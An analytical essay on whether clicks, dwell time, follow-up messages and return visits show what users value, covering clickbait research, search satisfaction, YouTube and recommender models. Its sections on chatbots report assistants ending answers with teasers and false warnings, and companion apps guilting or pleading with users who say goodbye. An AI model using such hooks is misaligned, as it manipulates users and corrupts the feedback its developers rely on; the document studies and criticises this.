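Wasike reviews several other studies that did find effects. Forward references draw more clicks but make the story seem less credible. Headlines that ask a question can reduce how well people understand the article, and people who keep seeing clickbait headlines come to find them more believable. These findings don't strictly contradict the null results, since a reader can trust one story less without losing trust in the media as a whole.

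If readers could learn to recognise clickbait, their clicks might become better evidence of what they value. Wasike tested whether a short tutorial could teach 858 American social media users to recognise it. Each participant judged ten headlines, said how likely they were to click on, read and share each story, and then read a tutorial. One group's tutorial explained forward references, emotional words and other clickbait techniques, while the control group's was about the opening sentences of news stories. Everyone then judged ten new headlines.

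Before the tutorial, people classified an average of 5.66 headlines out of ten correctly, when guessing would give 5. The trained group went from 5.64 to 5.90 and the control group from 5.68 to 5.84, a difference in improvement of a tenth of a headline, which could easily be chance. The training did significantly improve scores when Wasike counted only the clickbait headlines. It also reduced people's willingness to engage, from 2.99 to 2.85 on a five-point scale, against 2.83 to 2.79 in the control group. The reductions were significant for reading and sharing but not for clicking, which is the behaviour publishers count. These ratings were people's predictions of their own behaviour, made minutes after a brief tutorial on deceitful headlines.

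In the same study, people who followed the news more often and were more interested in it were more willing to engage with clickbait. Wanting information seems to make hooks more effective, which complicates the picture of clickbait readers as careless.

### Facebook's attempt to demote clickbait

Facebook had a commercial reason to distinguish clicks from reader satisfaction, because clickbait was crowding out posts from people's friends. When it announced its first measures against clickbait in August 2014, it reported a survey in which, 80% of the time, people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article before they clicked. Yet their clicks had been pushing teasers up the feed.

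Facebook responded by comparing clicks with what readers did next. If many people clicked on a link and came straight back to Facebook, the article probably hadn't given them what they expected. If many clicked but few liked, commented on or shared the post, that also counted against it. Facebook placed posts that did badly on these checks lower in people's feeds.

This should work fairly well against misleading headlines and gross exaggeration, where the reader sees within seconds that the article isn't what the headline promised. It can't do much about a teaser that leads to something mildly absorbing. A slideshow of celebrities' houses may hold people for ten minutes, and they may share it as well. The checks can also penalise good articles. Someone who looks up the symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection may find exactly what they need, leave quickly and have no wish to tell their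 friends. (How much reading time reveals in general is a larger question.)

In 2016 Facebook added a method that detected clickbait from a headline's wording rather than from readers' behaviour. Its staff labelled tens of thousands of headlines according to whether they withheld information needed to understand the story, and whether they exaggerated it in a way that created false expectations. Facebook trained a filter on those labels, much like a spam filter, and in 2017 began to detect the two problems separately. Such a filter can catch a teaser before anyone clicks on it, but it can't measure whether the article was worth reading, and a writer who learns which phrases trigger it can choose others. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias note that Upworthy and other publishers used curiosity headlines widely until Facebook changed its ranking.

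### Teasers at the end of a chatbot's answer

The check Facebook introduced in 2014 relied on how soon readers came back after leaving the site. A chatbot's teaser, the user's acceptance and the answer all appear in the same window, so there is no early return to measure. Even if the answer disappoints, the log still contains another message and may well contain another teaser.

Users had noticed hooks in chatbot replies by 2025. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarises a report in The Atlantic by Lila Shroff. ChatGPT kept offering her headache remedies, each supposedly quicker than the last. Complaints increased after OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026. According to MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, Reddit users were comparing examples by 7 March. One had asked about a shaggy haircut called a wolf cut, and the reply ended by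 mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin it, without saying what the mistake was.

In *Has anyone noticed the fear-driven prompt suggestions that GPT5.3 makes?*, a post on the forum Hacker News, a programmer complained that older GPT versions had listed related topics, while the new one added vague warnings. For example, it offered "two small tweaks" that would stop a coding tool from leaving half of an old system behind. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, a journalist describes asking what a heart valve replacement was. ChatGPT explained it well, then offered to list famous people who had had valve surgery, adding that there were "quite a few". The journalist accepted and lost half an hour reading about celebrities.

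These teasers resemble the headlines that did best at Upworthy. They give the subject, the number of items and what is at stake, but leave out only the item itself.

On 16 March, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". The entry does not explain what caused the phrasing. OpenAI did publish an explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, when it withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025.

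The blog post *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* argues that ChatGPT's teasers probably came from its system prompt, rather than from OpenAI training the model on users' reactions, with users rewarding teasers by replying. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation, and changing it doesn't involve any training. The post describes 450 runs of GPT-5 models, without a system prompt, on "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often drawn teasers on the ChatGPT website. None of the answers contained a teaser, and neither did any of the 864 answers that eight models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave to a wider set of questions. On the website, the teasers seemed to appear in several models at once and to vanish from all of them between 16 and 17 March.

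That is decent evidence against the simplest version of the training explanation, but it isn't conclusive. The post reports no run in which adding a system prompt brought the teasers back, and it says training could have left the models prone to using them. The timing is inferred partly from when people began complaining on social media. OpenAI had labelled a change in January 2026 as a system prompt update, and the March entry has no such label, but its absence is also weak evidence. The episode shows that a leading chatbot used teasers and that its developer came to regard them as a fault, but not that user feedback produced them.

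### Hooks that answer a goodbye

The best evidence of how well a teaser works, which can't be judged from complaints, comes from companion apps, where users talk to an artificial friend or partner. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these apps do when the user says goodbye.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations in three sets of records. They then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and coded them for emotional manipulation.

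Five of the apps replied manipulatively to 37.4% of farewells, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. Many of the manipulative replies protested that the user was leaving too soon or implied that the companion would suffer. Only 15.5% of them, or about 6% of all farewells on those five apps, fell into the category closest to a teaser, which De Freitas and colleagues call "fear of missing out". The audit measured how often the replies occur but not why. A company may have designed them, or a model may have learned them from fiction about clingy lovers.

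To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, an AI companion they had built. Each person then had to say goodbye, received one of six scripted replies, and could either leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you" and a plea to stay | 0.93 | 42 |
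| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |

The teaser easily outperformed the other tactics, including imaginary physical restraint. Part of its lead arose because users had to reply before Jessie could deliver the "one more thing." The messages were also short, at about five words each. In a sample of conversations that continued after the teaser, every participant expressed curiosity, often in words like "Sure what is it?"

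Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the teaser. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the teaser and the plain goodbye. The teaser raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The teaser worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need an established bond.

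"Enjoyment" here means that people expected continuing the conversation to be fun. De Freitas and colleagues didn't ask whether what the teaser promised was worth hearing, which would distinguish a good teaser from an empty one. The curiosity ratings also explain less than the averages suggest. In the second experiment, they accounted for only about 0.3 extra messages per person, whereas the same teaser had added more than three in the first. Some people may have thought it rude to leave while someone was talking. Of those who kept writing after any of the manipulative replies, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

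Developers may not be able to rely on manipulated users to correct the feedback by complaining or quitting. In a final study, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the six replies. The plea to stay and the grabbed arm made them much more inclined to give up the app and to warn others about it, but the teaser didn't. Intention to quit was 43 out of 100 after the teaser and 46 after a neutral goodbye, a difference well within chance. When the researchers asked directly, however, people rated the teaser as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, a difference that didn't show up in the reactions a company would normally collect.

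### Telling a teaser from a useful offer

Some offers to continue are honest. *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, acknowledges that such prompts may help inexperienced users who don't know how to respond. When a chatbot offers to turn a recipe into a shopping list, the user knows exactly what they would get, and many users wouldn't want the list unasked.

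The wording is not a reliable way to tell the difference. "If you want" can introduce a teaser or the shopping list, and a model that stopped using the phrase could still withhold things in plainer language. It is better to look at what the reply held back. The reply contains a teaser if the user's question already called for that item, or if stating it would have taken about as few words as advertising it, unless the chatbot first needed something from the user, such as a measurement or a choice.

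The examples in the table come from the complaints above and from *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for the model. The post's sample answers included offers of this type 13 days before OpenAI announced the fix.

| Item held back | Did the question call for it? | As short to state as to advertise? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake that ruins a wolf cut | Probably | Yes | Teaser |
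| Famous people with heart valve surgery | No | Yes, three names would do | Teaser |
| Whether a baseball signing harms competitive balance, after a question about the sport's long-term outlook | Yes | No | Teaser |
| The full code for one part of a program | Probably not | No | Useful offer |
| An arrow's trajectory, when the user hasn't given its speed | Yes | No | Useful request for information |

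The baseball offer comes from GPT-5.2, the older model in OpenAI's comparison, so the habit didn't begin with GPT-5.3. The programmer on Hacker News reported that the offer of code came with a warning that this part would make the difference between 80 elegant lines and 600 lines of "plumbing". The offer is useful, but the warning may well be exaggerated.

The "two small tweaks" are harder to excuse. If the coding tool would leave half of the old system behind without them, the original answer was defective and the user needed to know at once. Otherwise, the warning was false. Either way, the chatbot served the user badly, but a log would record only that the user replied.

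The test takes one more step for a chatbot's offer than for a headline, because a headline's article exists before anyone clicks. A chatbot writes the promised item only after the user accepts, and there may be nothing good to write. Developers could automatically accept a sample of offers, read the replies, and ask raters whether they belonged in the first answer. They could also compare the length of each reply with the length of the offer. This would catch offers that mislead as well as those that withhold information, without requiring any real user to accept one.

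Raters will disagree about what a question calls for. The journalist who asked what a heart valve operation is might have wanted the survival rate in the first answer, while a frightened patient might have been glad to choose when to see it. Teachers hold back answers so that students can try first. A developer who penalized every omission would get bloated replies. Penalizing every offer would be no better, and it would affect some models far more than others. In the blog post's 864 runs, where no answer contained a teaser, GPT-5.4 mini offered extra work in 71% of its answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 6%. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, asks fewer "unnecessary follow-up questions", which seems the right target, though deciding which questions are unnecessary still requires judging what the reader needed.

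## Does time spent show that a reader was satisfied?

People click on a headline before they see the article, so the click can't reflect what the article was like. *Dwell time*, the time between opening a page or item and leaving it, can reflect the reader's response to the content. Facebook used a form of it when it checked how soon readers came back from a link. Search companies had by then been working on the same idea for about a decade.

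### The 30-second rule

Asking searchers whether they are satisfied takes up their time and changes how they search. In *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (2005), Fox, Karnawat and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour that could indicate satisfaction instead. They built a browser that recorded what people did and asked them to rate the pages they visited and their search sessions as a whole. Clicks, dwell time and the way a session ended together predicted the ratings well. Very short visits suggested dissatisfaction, as did clicking on four or more results for one query.

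Other researchers and search companies took from this work a much simpler rule that counts a reader as satisfied with a clicked result if the visit lasts at least 30 seconds.

Time spent on a page is also harder to measure than it seems. A search engine records the click on a result and then nothing until the user clicks or searches again. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* gives the example of a search for "Garfield" in which the search engine recorded a visit of 145 seconds and the browser recorded 40. The user could have spent the other 105 seconds on another site or away from the computer.

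In *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014) describe two searches that the 30-second rule misclassifies. One person searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm", spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page and didn't get what they needed. Another wanted to know what to serve with chicken parmesan and found out in 19 seconds.

Kim and colleagues replaced the single threshold with two curves for each kind of click, one for the times of satisfied visits and one for the times of dissatisfied visits. They sorted clicks by the topic and type of the query and by the topic and reading level of the page. For each group they fitted gamma distributions, which statisticians often use for waiting times:

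f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k)

Here t is the dwell time, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and k sets its shape. If k is 1 or less, the shortest times are the most common. If k is greater than 1, the curve rises to a peak and then falls. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

| Reading level of the page | Most common time for a dissatisfied visit | Time after which the satisfied curve is higher |
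|---|---|---|
| Easy (US grade 2) | The shortest times | About 160 seconds |
| Moderate (grade 6) | About 30 seconds | About 175 seconds |
| Difficult (grade 12) | Over 50 seconds | Over 200 seconds |

On a page of moderate difficulty, then, the conventional mark of success was about the most typical length of an unsuccessful visit.

These cut-offs don't mean that a searcher who leaves after a minute is probably unhappy. The curves come from data with equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks, whereas human judges rated 82.8% of clicks in a more natural sample as satisfied, or 4.8 for every dissatisfied one. At that ratio, a visit of a given length is more likely to be dissatisfied than satisfied only if that length is more than 4.8 times as common among dissatisfied visits as among satisfied ones.

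The exact cut-offs are also less reliable than their order. To get enough data for the curves, Kim and colleagues labelled about 100,000 clicks automatically, counting a click as dissatisfied if the user then rephrased the query. They detected rephrased queries partly by the time between queries, which overlaps with dwell time, so the labels weren't fully independent of dwell time.

They tested the approach on 3,204 clicks labelled by human judges. Half were labelled as satisfied, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

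| Information given to the model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Dwell time alone | 56.8% |
| Facts about the query and page, without dwell time | 73.7% |
| The same facts plus dwell time | 74.2% |
| The same facts plus measures based on the two curves | 80.9% |

Dwell time alone predicted satisfaction little better than guessing, and adding it to the facts about the query and page made no significant difference. It became useful when the model could compare it with the expected times for that kind of click. But some of the curve-based measures described only those expected times, so not all of that last improvement came from timing the visit. The satisfaction ratings also came from judges who looked at the query and the page and estimated how satisfied the searcher had been.

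Differences between people matter as well as differences between pages. *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* found that satisfied searchers don't all behave alike, and that models fitted to individuals or groups predicted satisfaction better than one model for everyone.

### Readers who changed their minds

Yahoo had a similar problem with its home page, which mixed articles, slideshows and videos. In 2014 a team there led by Xing Yi proposed comparing each visit with others to the same type of item on the same type of device. The logarithms of dwell times roughly follow a bell curve, so the team could express a visit as the number of standard deviations above or below the average:

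z = (log t − average of log t) / standard deviation of log t

Suppose that readers typically spend 60 seconds on an article and 120 on a video, and that one standard deviation is a doubling of the time. If time is scored in standard deviations from what is typical for the format, a stay of 120 seconds scores 1 for an article and 0 for a video. This removes the advantage of slow formats, but a high score still means only that someone stayed unusually long, and somebody has to ask them to find out whether they were glad they did.

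In *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues had 32 people browse four 15-item lists of news on a phone. Participants reported how much they expected to like an item when they tapped it, how much they had liked it when they finished reading, and how much they had liked it again at the end of the list. A 2018 study by the same group had found that readers' opinions changed between these points and that the change was related to the quality of the news.

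Three experts had divided the items into high and low quality by accuracy, content, writing and headlines. Participants clicked on about 36% of the low-quality items they saw and 31% of the high-quality ones, probably because the low-quality items had more persuasive titles. But they spent less time on the low-quality items they opened and read a smaller part of them. Dwell time therefore matched quality better than clicks did in this study, as its supporters had hoped.

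| Correlation of liking with | Before reading | After reading | End of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader's own rating of content quality | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| The experts' label | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Part of the 0.82 correlation must come from asking the same person both questions at once, since someone who has just enjoyed an article will tend to call it good. The experts' labels don't have this problem, and their correlation with liking also more than doubled once people had read the article. It was still modest, so plenty of readers enjoyed articles that the experts thought poor, or were bored by good ones.

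### Long searches and short ones

Unlike readers of a news feed, who leave when they've had enough, people using a search engine may stay because they haven't found what they're looking for. In *Struggling or Exploring?*, Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) studied long Bing sessions, each with at least three different queries on related subjects. They distinguished *exploring*, an open-ended search to learn about several sides of a topic, from *struggling*, where someone has difficulty finding what they need.

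One person in the data searched for career advice, then for articles on employment issues, then for what a résumé is. The session lasted 12 minutes and looks like exploring. Another person spent 35 minutes trying to find out whether tax software bought one year would work the next, and entered almost the same query four times. A company that rewarded time spent would count the tax search as much more successful.

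Outside judges reviewed 3,000 sessions and labelled 40% as exploring, 36% as struggling and 23% as exploring with some struggle. More than three quarters of the exploring sessions succeeded, compared with fewer than half of the struggling ones, yet the average number of different queries was nearly the same (4.50 and 4.36). The judges could see every query, click and timestamp, but their agreement on the type of session was only 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to *Struggling and Success in Web Search* (Odijk, White and colleagues, 2015), struggling leaves people frustrated even when they eventually find what they wanted.

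The time people spent on each page was more informative than the number of queries. Explorers generally stayed longer on the pages they opened. Strugglers' times rose towards the end, mostly because of the last query, where many of them finally found the answer. But earlier research that Hassan and colleagues review found that people also spend longer on each page as their task gets harder.

The users' queries gave a better clue. Explorers moved away from their original wording as the session went on, while strugglers kept returning to it.

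The opposite error is to treat a short visit as a failure. Search engines used to count a query as unsuccessful if the user neither clicked on a result nor searched again. Li, Huffman and Tokuda pointed out in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009) that someone who types "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate on the results page and leave. They called this *good abandonment*.

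To estimate how common it was, Li and colleagues took samples of 400 to 1,000 Google queries that users hadn't followed with a click or another query within 24 hours. For each query, they judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it.

| Country | Mobile | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits. They include borderline cases, and Li and colleagues were guessing what the user wanted from the query alone. When they looked at the results Google had returned, they thought the page had clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of these mobile cases and 56% of those on computers. The other users may have left without what they needed. *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) describes telling satisfied users from those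 who gave up as a hard problem, because neither group clicks on a result.

Part of the problem arose because search engines improved. As they put more answers on the results page, more successful searches ended without a click and so looked like failures. The same problem applies to chatbots, which put nearly all their answers on the page.

### YouTube's two changes of target

YouTube switched from clicks to time on a far larger scale than any of these studies. Its early recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it began to favour watch time. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering there, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%, and that the company accepted the drop because it wanted to give viewers more value.

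In a 2016 paper, the YouTube engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin explained how the system learned to predict watch time. They trained a model to distinguish suggestions that people clicked on from those they ignored, but weighted each click by how long the person watched. The odds the model learned were therefore

total time watched / number of times people ignored the suggestion

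Suppose YouTube shows an honest thumbnail 1,000 times, and 100 people click and watch for an average of 6 minutes. The odds are 600/900, or 0.67. A misleading thumbnail gets 300 clicks from 1,000 showings, but people give up after a minute on average, so its odds are 300/700, or 0.43. The honest video ranks higher with a third of the clicks. (The true averages are 0.6 and 0.3 minutes per showing, and the approximation gets better as clicks get rarer.)

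Measuring watch time works well for videos that disappoint people quickly, but not for those that people keep watching and later regret. Goodrow admitted to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or improving at cooking. YouTube responded by asking viewers in surveys to rate a video they had watched from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict how they would have answered, much as a reward model predicts raters' choices.

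The surveys brought YouTube from engagement to satisfaction. A viewer can still give five stars to a documentary full of errors.

### What another message means

For a chatbot, the closest measures to watch time are the length of the conversation and whether the user sends another message. Meta recorded the second for its social chatbots. Both measures resemble the length of a search session more than the time spent on a page, so a high value can mean that the user is either struggling or exploring.

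After a chatbot explains why the sky is blue, the reader's next message can hint at how well the explanation worked. "What colour are sunsets on Mars?" suggests that it worked and made them curious. "What do you mean by scattering?" suggests that they didn't follow it. "But why does the light scatter at all?" may mean that the answer left out a step. If the explanation was all they wanted, they write nothing, much like good abandonment in web search, where people leave without clicking because the results page answered their question.

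Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a further message should change one's belief that the answer was good. In terms of odds, it says

odds after seeing the message = odds before × P(continues | good answer) / P(continues | bad answer)

Imagine 1,000 answers to factual questions, of which 700 are good. Users continue after 40% of the good answers and 50% of the bad ones. (All these numbers are made up.) The odds start at 700 to 300, or 2.33, and the fraction is 0.8, which gives 1.87, or a 65% chance that the answer was good. The news that the user continued has lowered the estimate by five percentage points. Sorting the messages by what they say has a much larger effect:

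| What the user does | After 700 good answers | After 300 bad answers | Chance the answer was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 420 | 150 | 74% |
| Continues, for any reason | 280 | 150 | 65% |
| Asks a new question | 175 | 30 | 85% |
| Asks for a missing part | 70 | 60 | 54% |
| Says they are confused | 35 | 60 | 37% |

Whether a further message suggests a good or a bad answer depends on the task. People who want help naming a café might continue after 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, because good suggestions give them something to work with. If the estimated chance that an answer was good again starts at 70%, a further message would raise it to 82%. A developer who applied one rule to both kinds of conversation would repeat the mistake of the 30-second threshold.

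Teasers at the end of answers make another message from the user worse evidence that the answer was good. If every answer ends with a teaser, and users continue 80% of the time whether the answer was good or bad, another message is no evidence of quality. If only the bad answers end with teasers, users might continue after 40% of the good answers and 80% of the bad ones. The chance that an answer was good then falls from 70% to 54% when the user continues. Training that rewards continuing would favour the bad answers.

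Developers can judge satisfaction better by reading the messages, or having a model read them, than by measuring time spent. Based on the search studies, they could check whether users move on to something new or keep rewording their original question. Luo, who studies how to detect struggle in web searches, argues that detecting it matters for assistants such as ChatGPT too. Luo's definition of struggle requires both significant effort and negative feelings such as frustration. This restriction is useful because a student who asks about the same step three times may be making slow progress and not mind.

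None of this helps with the users who stop, who are the majority in the example. A developer could use YouTube's method and ask a random sample of them whether they got what they needed, separately for each kind of request. That would replace many of the invented numbers in the table with measured ones, at least where "good" means that the user was satisfied. It would not reveal the mistake of a cook who now wrongly believes that reheating makes old rice safe, because the cook would have left after one answer and would report that it helped.

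## What have recommender systems shown about inferring value from behaviour?

Unlike chatbot users, people who scroll through a feed or watch videos mostly write nothing that developers can read, so the *recommender systems* that choose which existing items to show them depend on clicks, viewing times and visits. Most of these systems have relied on inferring what people want from what they choose, which economists call *revealed preference*.

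### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest wants more chips or hopes the host will move the bowl out of reach.

They model a user as having an impulsive System 1 and a deliberate System 2, and they treat System 2's preferences as what the user really wants. The user goes through a feed one item at a time. The *value* v is what an average item is worth to System 2, and the *outside option* W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere. The *span* q is the chance, after each item, that System 2 would still get value from another. The *moreishness* p is the chance that an item appeals to System 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without considering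 whether to leave.

A session then has two phases. While System 2 still wants more, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this phase lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to the user, who still can't leave until one of them fails to appeal to System 1. The second phase adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. Altogether,

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

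expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 anticipates the second phase. If the expected utility is negative, the user doesn't open the app at all. Suppose that v is 3 and W is 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Longer span | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
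| Slightly more moreish again | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The company can observe the number of items in a session but not the session's utility to the user. Two of these feeds produce sessions of nine items, but one gives the user three times as much utility as the other. If the company keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement rises until p reaches about 0.91, when sessions average 15 items and have zero utility. Beyond that, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only moreishness, the feed with the highest engagement always has zero utility. This happens even though the company in their model wants only to make its users happy.

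Lively content may be better as well as harder to put down, so moreishness isn't always bad. If v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, utility in this example is highest when p is about 0.55, where it reaches 11.5, compared with 10 for a feed with no appeal to System 1. But engagement peaks when p is about 0.94, where utility is again zero.

### Misleading engagement without impulse

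Engagement can be a misleading measure of value even when the user has perfect self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or have a longer span and a lower value. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With W still at 1 and p at 0, a user stays for two items of a guide with a value of 5 and a span of 0.5, which is worth 8 to them. They stay for ten items of a padded series with a value of 1.5 and a span of 0.9, which is worth only 5.

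A company can also lose value by serving the average user. In a made-up example, a site shows two items at a time. Popular items are worth 2 units to anyone who clicks on them, while a specialist item is worth 10 units to 5 users in 100 and nothing to the rest. Two popular items draw 90 clicks per 100 users, worth 180 units in total. One popular and one specialist item draw 85 clicks, five of them on the specialist item, worth 210 units in total. Choosing the pair with more clicks therefore loses value. This happens even though nobody in the example acts on impulse, because a click counts the same whether the item was worth 2 units or 10.

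Choosing content by engagement works well when no item is very moreish and all items have about the same value. If moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.05, value (v) stays within 0.1 of 3, and the best available feed produces sessions of five items, Kleinberg and colleagues' formula implies that choosing by engagement loses the user at most about 1.2 units out of roughly 10.

To find out whether these conditions hold, a company needs evidence besides session length. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A company could also ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. But minimising regretted time would be a poor goal, because regretted time is zero when people never open the app.

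### What return visits can reveal

People may decide whether to open an app more calmly than they decide whether to watch one more video, so return visits might be better evidence of value. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, developed this idea at Meta. They assume that each visit makes another more likely in two ways. A moreish session leaves an urge to come back that fades quickly, while a useful one gives a reason to come back that lasts. The expected rate of visits at time t is

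λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past visits, and the sum runs over the times t′ of those past visits. On average, a session triggers α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through value, and both depend on what the user saw. The β terms set how fast each effect fades. This model is called a Hawkes process.

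In most of the simulations, β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1. If time is in days and both α terms are 0.3, the end of a session raises the expected rate by 1.2 visits a day through impulse and 0.3 through value. A day later, impulse adds only 0.02 and value still adds 0.11. A return within the hour is therefore weak evidence that the last session was useful, and a return the next day is stronger evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data will separate the two effects. The effects must fade at different rates. The items must vary enough to reveal the user's tastes, and the company must already have an accurate description of each item. What the user sees also can't depend on when they visited before. Ordinary recommender systems are likely to break this last condition because they adapt to each user's behaviour.

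All the tests used simulated data. Choosing items by estimated value gave users the highest utility possible in the simulation. Choosing by engagement gave them only about half that much once their impulses conflicted even slightly with their considered interests. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would need 140 years to supply that much data, although a company could pool data from users with similar tastes.

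Habit is a more serious problem. The proof separates a fast effect from a slow one, but treating the slow one as value is an assumption, and habits are slow too. A habit of opening the same app at breakfast every day, whatever it showed the day before, would do little damage to the estimates because it mostly raises μ. But if weeks of moreish videos gradually strengthen the habit, the effect lasts and depends on the content, so the method would count it as value.

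Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addictive use. In their simulations, estimates of the user's tastes became very inaccurate when both effects faded at the same rate. They cite evidence that value and long-term use tend to go together, and they expect the method to point in roughly the right direction on average. That is plausible, but they report no test on real users.

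Counting return visits also misses the value of answers that fully meet a need. Someone who gets a clear answer to a tax question may not come back until the following year. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company can also raise its number of daily users by making sessions that leave people craving more. Both weaknesses apply to OpenAI's count of return visits to ChatGPT.

### Comparing ratings with choices

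Another approach is to combine what people choose with what they say afterwards. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two scores for each user. *Enrichment*, u, is what the user genuinely wants from it, and *temptation*, v, is its immediate pull. Both scores affect what people choose and how they rate it, but with different weights:

choice score = c·u + (1 − c)·v

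feedback score = f·u + (1 − f)·v

The crucial assumption is that f is larger than c, meaning that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. Subtracting the choice score from the rating score then gives (f − c)(u − v), so an item that people rate well but seldom choose has more enrichment than temptation. In an experiment on phone news by Lu and colleagues, readers' liking for an item matched the experts' judgements better after they had read it than before, which gives the assumption some support.

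It might seem best to recommend whatever has the most enrichment. One of the three authors tried something similar by ordering *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix on DVD. The disc went back four months later, unwatched. The author finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. What a user gains depends on what they actually watch, and that depends on the alternatives. Suppose c is 0.4 and f is 0.8:

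| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding documentary | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Lively documentary | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Celebrity slideshow | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Outside option: another app | 1 | 7 | 4.6 | |
| Outside option: studying for an exam | 9 | 1 | 4.2 | |

If the user would otherwise open the other app, recommending the demanding documentary fails because the app has a higher choice score. The lively documentary is then the better recommendation and gives the user 6 units of enrichment. But if the user ought to be studying, either documentary would draw them away from something better, so the service should recommend nothing, which few companies would want to do.

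In simulations and on MovieLens film ratings, Anwar and colleagues' method did better than recommenders based on choices alone or enrichment alone. But the method depends on estimated weights, and if temptation affects ratings as much as it affects choices, the ratings add no information.

### What it costs users to correct the system

Users could also try to correct a recommender system by ignoring tempting items so that it learns to show them better ones. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates when this is worth the effort.

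Suppose that tempting items are worth 8 to a user and quieter ones are worth 10, but the system shows tempting items by default because other users favour them. Refusing one costs the user 8 now and brings items worth 10 from then on. If the user values each step at γ times the one before, accepting the tempting items is worth 8/(1 − γ) in total and refusing is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing therefore pays only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali restates this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which must be longer than

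value of quieter item / (value of quieter item − value of tempting item)

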